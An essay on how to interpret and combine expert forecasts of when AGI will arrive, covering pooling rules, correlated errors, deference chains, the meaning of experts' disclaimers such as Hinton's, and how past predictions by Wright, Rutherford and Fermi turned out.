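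The choice between Elga and Kelly matters less for an outsider than for the experts. Kelly would let a forecaster keep her view if she had read the evidence correctly, but an outsider who can't read the evidence doesn't know which forecaster that is. The outsider mostly has the forecasters' stated opinions and whatever she can learn about their reliability. If she can't rank them, she gives them roughly equal weight on either view.

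### Averaging 1% and 30%

She then needs a rule for combining their probabilities, which is called pooling. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2030 and another gives it 30%. Their plain average is 15.5%. The other common method is to turn each probability into odds and take the geometric mean, which for $n$ forecasters is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

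The two experts' odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and 30 to 70, or 0.4286. Their product is 0.00433, and the square root of that is 0.0658, which corresponds to a probability of about 6%. A planner can therefore get a risk of 15.5% or about 6% from the same two experts, depending on the rule used to combine their estimates.

The plain average makes sense if the experts use rival models and the reader thinks one of the models is right but has no idea which. The reader then gives 1% and 30% each a 50% chance of being the right figure, which comes to 15.5%.

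The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are looking at the same evidence and misjudging how strong it is. Such mistakes multiply the odds, so an expert who treats the evidence as twice as strong as it is will double them. Taking the geometric mean of the odds lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel. It also gives the same answer whether the reader pools the forecasts and then updates on new evidence, or lets each expert update first and then pools. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if AGI is coming before 2030 as if it isn't. The reader gets 11.6% either way. With plain averages, she gets 26.8% if she pools first and 24.1% if the experts update first.

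But a single overconfident expert can badly distort a geometric mean. If the first forecaster said 0.01% instead of 1%, the pooled figure would fall from 6% to about 0.7%, while the plain average would hardly change. The geometric mean can also give inconsistent totals when a forecast covers several periods. Suppose the first forecaster gives 1% to the years before 2030 and another 1% to the 2030s, while the second gives 30% to each. Pooling their odds separately gives about 6% for each period, or 12% in total, but pooling their odds for the whole time up to 2040 gives about 15%. A plain average gives the same total either way.

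Averaging experts' probabilities gives the wrong answer when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors start from an even chance that a patient is ill, and each runs an independent test that on its own raises the chance to 70%. Together the two results raise it to about 84%, but any average of the doctors' estimates is still 70%.

Epoch AI used both rules in a review of timeline forecasts. It took a weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasts from formal models and a weighted geometric mean of the odds from human judgement. This fits the reasoning above if the models are rivals and the people are judging similar evidence. The pooled medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. Among the judgements, Epoch gave 17% of the weight to Cotra's forecast and 12% to Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's forecast drew on Cotra's work, so the pool partly counted her work twice.

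The choice of average matters less for the three forecasters in the dialogue. They put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, 20% and 6%, which gives a plain average of about 25% and a geometric mean of about 20%.

### Where the three forecasters went next

All three have changed their minds since 2023. Kokotajlo's date had drifted to 2030, but in April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected. He has since moved it earlier again.

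Erdil has changed his estimate by the most years. In a later comment on the dialogue, he cut his median from 40 years to 30, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown so fast. By April 2025 his median was about 20 years, and he saw a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within 10, as he explained in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He estimated that AI able to do all remote work would bring in about $20 trillion a year. Revenue at the chipmaker NVIDIA would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much without far more computing power and data.

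Better test results may not close the remaining gap. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI notes that people can expect similar progress on benchmarks, or standard AI tests, and still disagree about when AGI will come. Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, disagree about how much benchmarks show about real work.

Cotra's 13 years would have meant 2036. She shortened her timelines substantially after AI improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at programming tasks lasting a few hours. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of an interview with her, she expects AI that beats the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. This is a slightly different test from the one in the dialogue. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026),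 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her programming forecasts from January already looked much too conservative.

The three experts' dates are closer together than they were, but this agreement is worth less than it seems because two of them defer to the same person. Cotra wrote under the dialogue that she now defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to people like him, because they know the arguments as well as she does and use AI far more. Kokotajlo partly defers to Greenblatt too.

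### When a hundred experts are worth three

A simple formula shows how much less. Suppose $n$ experts estimate a number, such as the year AGI will arrive, and are equally accurate on average. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their average has variance

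$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent experts would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the errors of 100 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average forecast is only about as reliable as the average of 3.3 independent experts, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7 ≈ 3.3. Adding experts helps a great deal only when their errors are largely independent.

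| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A group of experts whose errors have a correlation of $r$ can never be worth more than $1/r$ independent experts, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.3, asking another 990 experts after the first 10 adds almost nothing. It would be more useful to add one expert whose errors have different causes, even if that person is somewhat less accurate.

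Nobody knows the right value of $r$ for AI timelines, because AGI has not arrived and nobody can yet measure the forecasters' errors. We can't infer it from agreement between forecasts, since experts might agree because they are all correct. But there are good reasons to think it is well above zero. Many forecasters rely on METR's measurements, so a flaw in METR's tests would push their dates the same way. The updates toward earlier dates in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) may well have been justified, but if the forecasters were all reacting to the same few results, the updates don't each count as a separate discovery.

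Experts can also share errors because of who chooses to enter their field. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) points out that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. People who already believe in God may be more likely to take up the subject. In 2021, Lifland assumed that people who expected advanced AI soon were more likely to work on AI and its dangers, and he kept his own median at 2060 partly for that reason. This was a reasonable adjustment, though he has since moved his median a quarter of a century earlier.

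### Chains of deference

Clarke worried that hardly anyone who states a timeline has worked it out themselves. People repeat a date they heard from someone they respect, and their listeners take it as an independent opinion. He suspected that a community's knowledge of timelines might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, a thousand stated timelines could be worth no more than those ten people's estimates. If the ten also influenced one another enough for their errors to have a correlation of 0.3, the thousand timelines would be worth fewer than three independent estimates.

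People can end up repeating each other's guesses even when everyone is being sensible. In a laboratory experiment by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, people had to guess which of two urns was in use. Two thirds of the balls were light in one urn and dark in the other. Each person privately drew a ball, put it back, and announced a guess aloud. Suppose the first two people draw light balls and guess the light urn. The third draws a dark ball, but two light draws against one dark still favour the light urn, so she guesses light as well. Everyone after her does the same, whatever they draw, so even the hundredth guess adds no information. Before anyone draws, there is a one in nine chance that the first two draws will both point to the wrong urn.

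Another commenter on Clarke's post describes a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. He spoke to some of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis. AI reached the milestone about a year later, as Hassabis had predicted. But a listener who counted these as a dozen separate opinions would have been far too confident, because almost all of them came from one man.

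Today's leading forecasters do much more work of their own, but they still influence one another. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates how long AI's boost to programmers takes to double. His data suggested about three and a half months, but he settled on five, "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland recalls that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. If Cotra and Kokotajlo shorten their timelines in response, a reader might count three experts changing their minds when only one has found new reasons.

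Even one person's methods can be less independent than they look. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when AI will take over programming gave him almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The methods used different data: AI's measured ability at long tasks, the boost AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. But he chose the key assumptions for all three. According to the update, its authors may have unconsciously favoured assumptions that suited their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

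Clarke recommends that people say whom they are deferring to, and ask the same of anyone who gives them a date. It also helps to separate a forecaster's own impression, based only on the arguments and evidence as she sees them, from her all-things-considered view, which also allows for what other people think. The all-things-considered view is the better guide to her own decisions, but her own impression is more useful to anyone who wants to pool her forecast with others.

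Suppose one expert gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2035, and three others would each say 10% on their own. If the three move halfway towards the first out of respect, they will each report 25%. A listener who averages the four reports gets about 29%, while the average of the experts' independent estimates is 17.5%. She has unknowingly given the first expert 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

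It is hard for forecasters to separate their own estimates from other people's influence. A person may think a technical argument convinced her when she was actually swayed by her admiration for the speaker. She may also have heard only one side's arguments because of whom she talks to. One forecaster in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's case for spreading forecasts over a wide range of dates, usually states probabilities close to their own impressions to avoid starting a chain of deference. But the forecaster finds it hard to remove other people's influence completely, because those impressions came from talking to so many of them.

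## What follows when experts say they do not know

Even forecasters who have made estimates often say they don't trust them. A disclaimer is an expert's statement that the expert, or anyone, lacks the knowledge to forecast something. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has often given one when asked how soon AI will overtake people. But he has made several different claims in these disclaimers, and a listener should respond to each differently.

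### Four kinds of disclaimer

Some disclaimers describe a wide distribution. In an interview that Technology Times republished, Hinton said the crunch would probably come in five to 20 years, but that he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or 100 years. A planner can use this forecast as a reason to take both early and late dates seriously. The range already includes Hinton's uncertainty, so a listener who accepts it and then discounts it for being vague counts the same doubt twice.

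An expert may also give a number but say he has little confidence in it. Hinton predicted in a post that digital intelligence would overtake people in 5 to 20 years, and added that he wasn't at all sure. *Geoffrey Hinton*, Improve the News' list of his public claims, dates the post to 3 May 2023. He has also put the chance of AI eventually taking control at 10 to 20%, which according to PPC Land he called "just a wild guess".

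An example with two coins shows how this differs from a wide distribution. A woman gives heads a 50% chance on an ordinary coin and on a bent coin that a stranger hands her. Ten heads in a row would hardly change her estimate for the ordinary coin, but they should make her expect another head from the bent one, because she knew much less about it to begin with. An expert who calls his number a guess is telling listeners that it is like her estimate for the bent coin, and that modest evidence should move it a long way.

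Myle reports in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at something like a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible. Christiano said his confidence was low because there were no past cases to compare it with and no model that could produce a settled figure.

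Some experts refuse to estimate a date. In 2016, after a Google DeepMind program had beaten a champion at the board game Go, an interviewer asked Hinton how long it would be before machines had human-level abilities. According to Business Insider, he answered "More than five years" and refused to say anything about later dates. This lower bound turned out to be correct, but listeners could not learn from it whether to expect such machines in 2025 or 2095.

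The broadest disclaimer is that nobody can know. In a later interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, Hinton compared the future to fog, saying that people can see one or two years ahead and beyond that "have no idea". This claim is about everyone, so if it is true, a listener should also give less weight to all the other experts she planned to consult. It goes further than Hinton's remark in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that "Nobody really knows", which leaves open the possibility that somebody could find out.

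Hinton still gives dates. According to Analytics India Magazine, he once expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, and in his 2024 Romanes Lecture he gave it a 50% chance of doing so within 20. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports his latest range as three to 10 years, under a headline saying that AI could be more intelligent than humans in three years. Even three years is further ahead than the one or two that he says people can see. He might mean that the rough date of one event is easier to foresee than what the world will look like. Or he may just be answering interviewers who keep asking for a number.

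### An extrapolation with 22 authors

In September 2026, Hinton signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper that contains a dated forecast and several disclaimers. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to carry out AI research projects lasting months.

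A note bases this on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which at first doubled about every seven months but has doubled about every three since 2024. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take an expert one working day. In the 21 months or so from September 2026 to mid-2028, that length would double seven times at the faster rate, reaching 128 working days, or about six months of work. At the slower rate it would double three times, reaching eight days, and would not reach 128 until the autumn of 2030. The choice of rate therefore shifts the "tentative" forecast by more than two years, even if the trend continues and the measure reflects real research.

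The paper is more exact about another uncertainty, whether progress would speed up after AI had taken over all AI research. This depends partly on the returns to research effort, or $r$. Better AI amounts to more researchers, but further improvements also get harder to find. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues take estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would not accelerate.

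They also discuss why their estimates of $r$ could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data come from, so some progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which might make them too low. This is much more useful to a reader than a general statement that the future is uncertain, because she knows what new evidence would change the answer.

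The abstract says that AI is "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years, and only the body of the paper calls the extrapolations tentative. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research group where two of the authors work, attributes the strongest version of the claim to "some experts", who think full automation could come within a few years.

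One of those experts is probably Clark. In May he wrote that there was a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. He calls this a reluctant view because its implications are so large (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). His reluctance is about whether he likes the conclusion, so it isn't a reason to lower the 60%. The joint paper does not include his estimate or anyone else's. It had to be acceptable to 22 people, including economists, a philosopher and employees of rival companies, so its caution may be a compromise between people whose own views are more certain but differ from one another's.

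### How much less to move

A simple model shows how an expert's low confidence should affect a listener's forecast. Suppose the listener's median for AGI is 30 years away and an expert says 10. The model uses the logarithms of the years, so that a doubling from 5 years to 10 counts as much as one from 50 to 100. If her standard deviation is 1 in natural logarithms, she sees about a two in three chance that AGI will arrive in 11 to 82 years, which is within a factor of 2.7 of her median.

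She then weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its spread. If her median is $m_0$ with spread $s_0$, and the expert's is $m_1$ with spread $s_1$, her new median $m$ is given by

$$\ln m = \frac{\ln m_0 / s_0^2 + \ln m_1 / s_1^2}{1/s_0^2 + 1/s_1^2}$$

If the expert's spread is 0.5, his precision is 4 and hers is 1. The weighted average is (3.40 + 4 × 2.30) / 5 = 2.52, or about 12 years. If his spread is 2, his precision is 0.25, and the average is (3.40 + 0.25 × 2.30) / 1.25 = 3.18, or about 24 years. Before she heard him, she gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving within ten years. The confident forecast raises this to 31%, and the unconfident one to 16%.

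The disclaimers lead to a later date for AGI here, 24 years away rather than 12, only because she started with a late date. The same calculation gives different results for other starting points.

| Her median before | Expert says | Her median after, if his spread is 0.5 | If his spread is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 10 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 30 years | 50 years | 45 years | 33 years |
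| 5 years | 10 years | 9 years | 6 years |

A reader should change her estimate less when an expert is unsure than when the expert is confident. If she expected AGI in five years, she should expect it sooner after hearing "ten, but I'm really not sure" than after hearing a confident "ten".

Hinton's post of May 2023 is close to the example, because it gave a range of 5 to 20 years, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10. If he meant that the date had an 80% chance of falling in that range, his spread was about 0.54. If his lack of confidence meant a spread of 2, the chance was only 27%. The narrow spread implies a 90% chance of AI overtaking people within 20 years, and the wide one implies 64%. In a lecture the next year he put that chance at 50%, which is closer to the wide spread, so he seems to have been serious about his lack of confidence.

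The spread in the formula should be the listener's own estimate of how far wrong the expert could be. What he says about his confidence is only part of her evidence for that estimate. A company leader's failure to hedge when he names a year does not by itself justify a spread of 0.5. An expert who explains exactly why his estimate is uncertain may deserve more weight than one who has never considered how his own could be wrong. The formula also assumes that the expert's evidence is new to the listener. If she got her 30 years partly by reading him, she would be counting some of his evidence twice.

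Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, doubts that asking more people helps. In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), he says that surveying scientists about how uncertain they feel produces an accurate average but no certainty. He compares it to the bundles of risky mortgages that banks sold as safe bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. But averaging does create knowledge when people's errors are independent. In the model, 16 independent experts who each say 10 years with a spread of 2 would move the listener to 12 years, exactly as far as one expert who says 10 years with a spread of 0.5.

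The mortgage bonds failed largely because so many borrowers defaulted at the same time, and experts on AI may likewise all be wrong together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the listener's uncertainty would not fall below about 18 years, however many experts she asked. Evans says that the experts "can all be wrong at the same time", which is a better argument than his general one against averaging.

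### The panel that fell silent

"I don't know" might also be evidence about when AGI will arrive. If experts would become surer as AGI approached, their uncertainty now is a sign that it is not very close. Suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. She also thinks an expert would say "I don't know" 75% of the time if AGI will arrive by then and 90% of the time if it won't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the expert would say it in 225 of the 300 where AGI arrives within ten years and in 630 of the other 700. Hearing it should lower her estimate to 225 in 855, or about 26%. If the expert would be equally likely to say it in either case, her estimate should not change.

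Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that until very shortly before AGI arrives, experts would be about as uncertain as they would be if it were still far off. In 2017 he described a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others kept quiet. During questions, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within the next two years.

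After a silence, two panellists made suggestions, sounding much less certain than they had about AGI. One suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then got 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist felt confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. Yudkowsky says a new method reached about 70% a few months later, which was still below 80% but probably closer than the panellist had expected.

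Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can tell what AI won't be able to do in ten years should easily be able to name something it won't be able to do in two. He took the panel's silence to mean that it had no model of future progress behind its statements about AGI. In his view, people who say AGI is decades away often mean only that they can't see how to build it with today's tools, and they would feel the same whether it was fifty years off or two. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both doubted their own breakthroughs a few years before achieving them. A typical researcher's ignorance is especially weak evidence, because the date depends on what the most advanced project knows.

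This is one man's anecdote, told to support a view he already held. He names neither the conference nor the panellists, though he says Demis Hassabis was there. The silence could also have other explanations. He had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which is hard to work out on stage because the best answer lies just beyond what will be possible. He adds that everyone knew Hassabis might set DeepMind to work on whatever they named.

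Forecasters can also know something about the long run without being able to predict the next step. An insurer can't say which of its customers will die this year, but it can be fairly sure how many will be alive in fifty years. The panel would have needed something like the insurer's mortality tables, though, and according to Yudkowsky nobody offered any. His story is a reason to distrust confident late dates that come without a model. It doesn't make early dates likely, and he says "fifty years" might happen to be right.

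### Cowen, Alexander and the starship

People also draw conclusions about what to do from this uncertainty. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can predict the long-term results of a radically new technology, just as nobody at the time foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He therefore considered human extinction caused by AI only a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and thought society should "take the plunge".

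Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses Cowen of reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander says that people had made the same mistake about timelines for years. They said nobody could know when advanced AI would arrive and then behaved as if it would take a long time. Alexander himself thought survival more likely than extinction, which he put at 33%.

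Alexander was not sure how Cowen's argument was supposed to work, and he considered three possibilities. To test them, he imagined that astronomers had seen an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth.

Cowen might mean that hardly anything has ever killed off humanity, so without strong evidence the chance that AI will do so must be very low. But there are no past starships to count, and the estimate for AI depends on what one counts instead. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one, and says the new species replaced the old one every time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. The species comparison is loose, but rejecting it requires a reason, and someone who gives one is no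 longer relying on ignorance.

Or he might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a chance of about 1%. The aliens on the starship could be scientists, traders or missionaries, or they could be long dead. Anyone could make the danger look as small as they liked by inventing enough harmless stories about the aliens. The calculation works only if all the stories are equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are.

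The last possibility was that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and there was no evidence that it couldn't, either.

Alexander's rule is that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. Anyone who gives a different number is claiming to know something and ought to say what. Hinton has applied nearly the same rule to extinction. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying that with two alternatives and very little understanding, "you should say 50 per cent", which he calls a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Pascal.

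But the result depends on how one divides up the alternatives, which makes the rule useless for AI timelines. Someone who claims total ignorance of when AGI will arrive would say 50% if asked whether it will come before 2050. If asked about 2040 instead, she would also say 50%, which leaves no chance for the 2040s. Offered four options (before 2030, the 2030s, the 2040s, and later or never), she would give each 25%, and her probability of AGI before 2050 would be 75%, even though she had learned nothing new. Alexander found the same flaw in counting outcomes for the starship.

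He could reply that the rule applies only to nonsense words, and that everyone knows something about AI. That seems right, but then neither he nor Cowen can derive a probability from ignorance alone. Learning how little anyone knows should make people less worried if they thought disaster was almost certain, and more worried if they thought it was almost impossible.

Cowen's post also contains a more careful argument that doesn't fit any of the three readings. He says that destruction is easy to describe while the ways a society holds together are not, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become. If so, a listener should give a persuasive story of catastrophe less weight than it seems to deserve. Much like the larger spread in the model above, this would leave her nearer to her starting point, and Cowen would still need to defend starting from "it will probably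 be fine".

### A wait that never gets shorter

Sceptics sometimes complain that experts have been saying for decades that AGI is about 30 years away. That can be what a consistent forecaster would say. Suppose AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it does not arrive in ten years is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or 74%, so the chance that it does is

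$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

If the chance of AGI arriving is 3% each year, the expected wait is 1 / 0.03, or about 33 years. If ten years go by without AGI, there is still a 26% chance that it will arrive in the next ten, and the expected wait is still 33 years. Similarly, when you roll a die until a six comes up, the expected number of rolls remaining is six, however many have already failed.

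A government that heard "33 years" every year and planned to start preparing when the figure fell to ten would still be waiting when AGI arrived. AGI could also come sooner than the expected wait suggests, because a few very long waits raise the average. The median wait is about 23 years, and there is a 14% chance of AGI within five.

A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of AGI arriving might reason correctly and still move her expected date further away as time passes. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The expected wait is 100 years at 1% and 20 years at 5%, which averages to 60. Ten years without AGI are more likely if the yearly chance is 1%, so after ten such years she should raise her probability for 1% from 50% to about 60%. Her expected wait is then about 68 years.

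This model leaves out visible progress. An AI system that does something new can raise the chance of AGI in the following year, and Hinton shortened his range from 30–50 years to 3–10 years because he thought he had seen signs of such progress. A constant chance fairly describes the view that AGI depends on a discovery that could come at any time without warning.

### Whether anyone can know that nobody can know

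Saying that nobody can forecast AGI is also a claim about the world, and backing it up may take some expertise. Meteorologists can say that detailed weather forecasts stop being useful after about two weeks because they understand how small errors in measuring today's weather grow. Hinton put the limit of visibility in his fog at about five years in 2016, and later at one or two, but he gave no such explanation or method for either figure.

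Evans says that the authorities "don't know, and don't agree" because there is no theory of what general intelligence is, why people have more of it than dogs, or why today's AI models work as well as they do. He contrasts this with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had a theory of gravity and of rockets. Given the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel, even Isaac Newton could have worked out whether it would reach the moon. With AI, we can see progress, but we don't know how much more is needed to reach general intelligence.

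Forecasting is harder without a theory, but people forecast eclipses from recorded patterns long before they had a theory of gravity. Evans thought no such pattern was available for AI, since we "can't plot people and ChatGPT on a chart" and extend the line until they meet. Less than a year later, METR published something quite close to that, a chart of the longest tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people. The chart doesn't fully resolve his objection, because nobody has shown what length of task would amount to AGI. But forecasters now have a trend to argue about, so "nobody can know" is harder to defend than it was when he wrote.

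He is also more candid than most about how he handles his uncertainty. He says that nobody knows, but he expects AI to become "just" more software and automation, as in earlier waves, and says he prefers this answer. That may be a sensible starting point, but it is a forecast, and his argument about missing theories supports it no better than it supports the opposite forecast.

An outsider who says that nobody knows is also claiming to know what people inside the leading companies have and haven't worked out. She could more easily defend the claim that no *public* method has a good record. She could check this by looking at past forecasts, or by examining what each method would need in order to work, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have done for the risk of extinction. A limit like Hinton's can be checked in the same way, because if forecasts made three years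 ahead regularly beat guessing, people can predict more than two years ahead.

The claim that nobody can know when AGI will arrive needs evidence like any other, and a listener can check it without first becoming an expert on AGI. The listener might ask the person making the claim how he found out. If he has only tried to imagine the future and failed, he has shown only that he himself doesn't know.

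### Numbers without their disclaimers

Many listeners never hear the disclaimer. In 2016, Hinton said that machines would take more than five years to reach human level, and he refused to say anything about dates beyond that. Business Insider presented this lower bound as a prediction, with a headline that had machines reaching human level "in 5 years".

In June 2024, Benzinga reported in a headline that Hinton had warned AI could wipe out humanity in 5 to 20 years. In the interview, he gave that range for AI becoming smarter than people, which he thought had a 50% chance of happening. He put no number on a takeover after that, saying he did not know how likely it was, though it seemed to him quite likely.

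Amar Ujala's headline gave only the low end of the range "three to 10 years." In the model above, a listener who starts with a median of 30 years and assigns the estimate a spread of 0.5 should move to about eight years after hearing the whole range, which has a geometric midpoint of about five and a half. If she read only the headline, she would move to about five.

Leaving out an expert's statement of low confidence can do more damage. The listener who heard an expert say ten years moved to an estimate of 12 years if the expert seemed sure and 24 if he didn't. If a newspaper quotes the forecast accurately but omits "but I have little confidence in this", its readers will expect AGI in half the time they should.

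Reports can also make a forecast appear to be the view of people who only mentioned it. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* ("The age of AI developing AI: scholars warn of an 'intelligence explosion'"), a Korean news story (정, 2026), says the 22 researchers believed that most months-long AI research projects could be automated within two years. The researchers had written that some tentative extrapolations suggested this. The story keeps the word "could", but a reader would think that 22 eminent people had each arrived at the date, when they had agreed to mention a trend line that came mainly from METR, whose measurements many other forecasters also use.

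The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, similarly complained that people reacting to Hinton's warnings in 2023 noticed how frightened he was and how many other experts shared his fears, but ignored his level of confidence that the fears would come true. Hinton has continued to mention his uncertainty. In late 2025, he predicted mass unemployment but added a caution about all predictions, including his own (Fortune, 2025).

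Hedges take few words. The September paper ends with the warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Axios's headline for its report on the paper, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson 2026), keeps both the "may" and the condition, and the full headline is 13 words long.

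## How past expert predictions turned out

Looking at how similar expert predictions turned out can help in judging a claim that AGI is decades away, or two years away. Some of the most famous wrong predictions came from people who knew their subject as well as anyone alive, and two were about inventions that the forecasters later built themselves.

### Fifty years, moonshine and one chance in ten

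Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew in December 1903. He had distrusted himself ever since making the prediction, according to the quotation in TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. But he may never have had much faith in the figure. In May 1900 he had written to Octave Chanute, a fellow enthusiast, that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He also kept working on flight after 1901, which he probably would not have done if he had been sure it was fifty years away.

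In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists used at the time, which was to split atoms by firing particles at them and took far more energy than it released. But nobody had yet discovered that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others. Nine years after his remark, a reactor in Chicago used this chain reaction.

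Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, thought in 1939 that there was a 90% chance it couldn't be done. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see one in ten such events happen, so the outcome alone doesn't show that his estimate was bad, though people tell it as a story about a great scientist getting it wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses the story, believes Fermi also said in 1940 that fission power was fifty years away if it was possible at all, but admits he has lost the reference.

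### Why most experts see it late

Yudkowsky used these cases in 2017 to explain why experts are so often surprised. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, and most experts are not among them. They judge the date by how hard the problem looks to them, and they rarely allow for techniques they haven't heard of. Three months before Fermi succeeded, he knew how to do it, but a physicist outside the project might still have said fifty years. Yudkowsky adds that some eminent people still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew.

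Working at the frontier doesn't solve the problem, because the work there is always hard. Companies don't pay researchers large salaries for easy work. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go to reach a point when everything the whole field could do with neural networks would take one graduate today a week. The most common answer was five years. A researcher who struggles with this year's tools therefore learns little about what will be easy with the tools available in five years, just as Rutherford learned little about reactors from splitting atoms a few at a time.

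This is a good reason to discount a typical researcher's estimate of "decades", but a weaker reason to trust the leading researchers, because Wright and Fermi were the best-informed people and were still wrong two or three years before they succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks that even insiders can rarely make confident predictions of timing more than a year or two ahead.

Whether AI is like flight and fission in this respect depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, separate "grind", which takes lots of hard work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, take a good deal of creative work and often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Mathematicians, however, hardly ever try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the 19th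 century. An outsider with a good chart might predict when grind will be finished about as well as an insider could, but neither can predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala complain that many people who forecast AI from the growth of computing power never argue that computing power is enough.

### Forecasts that came too early

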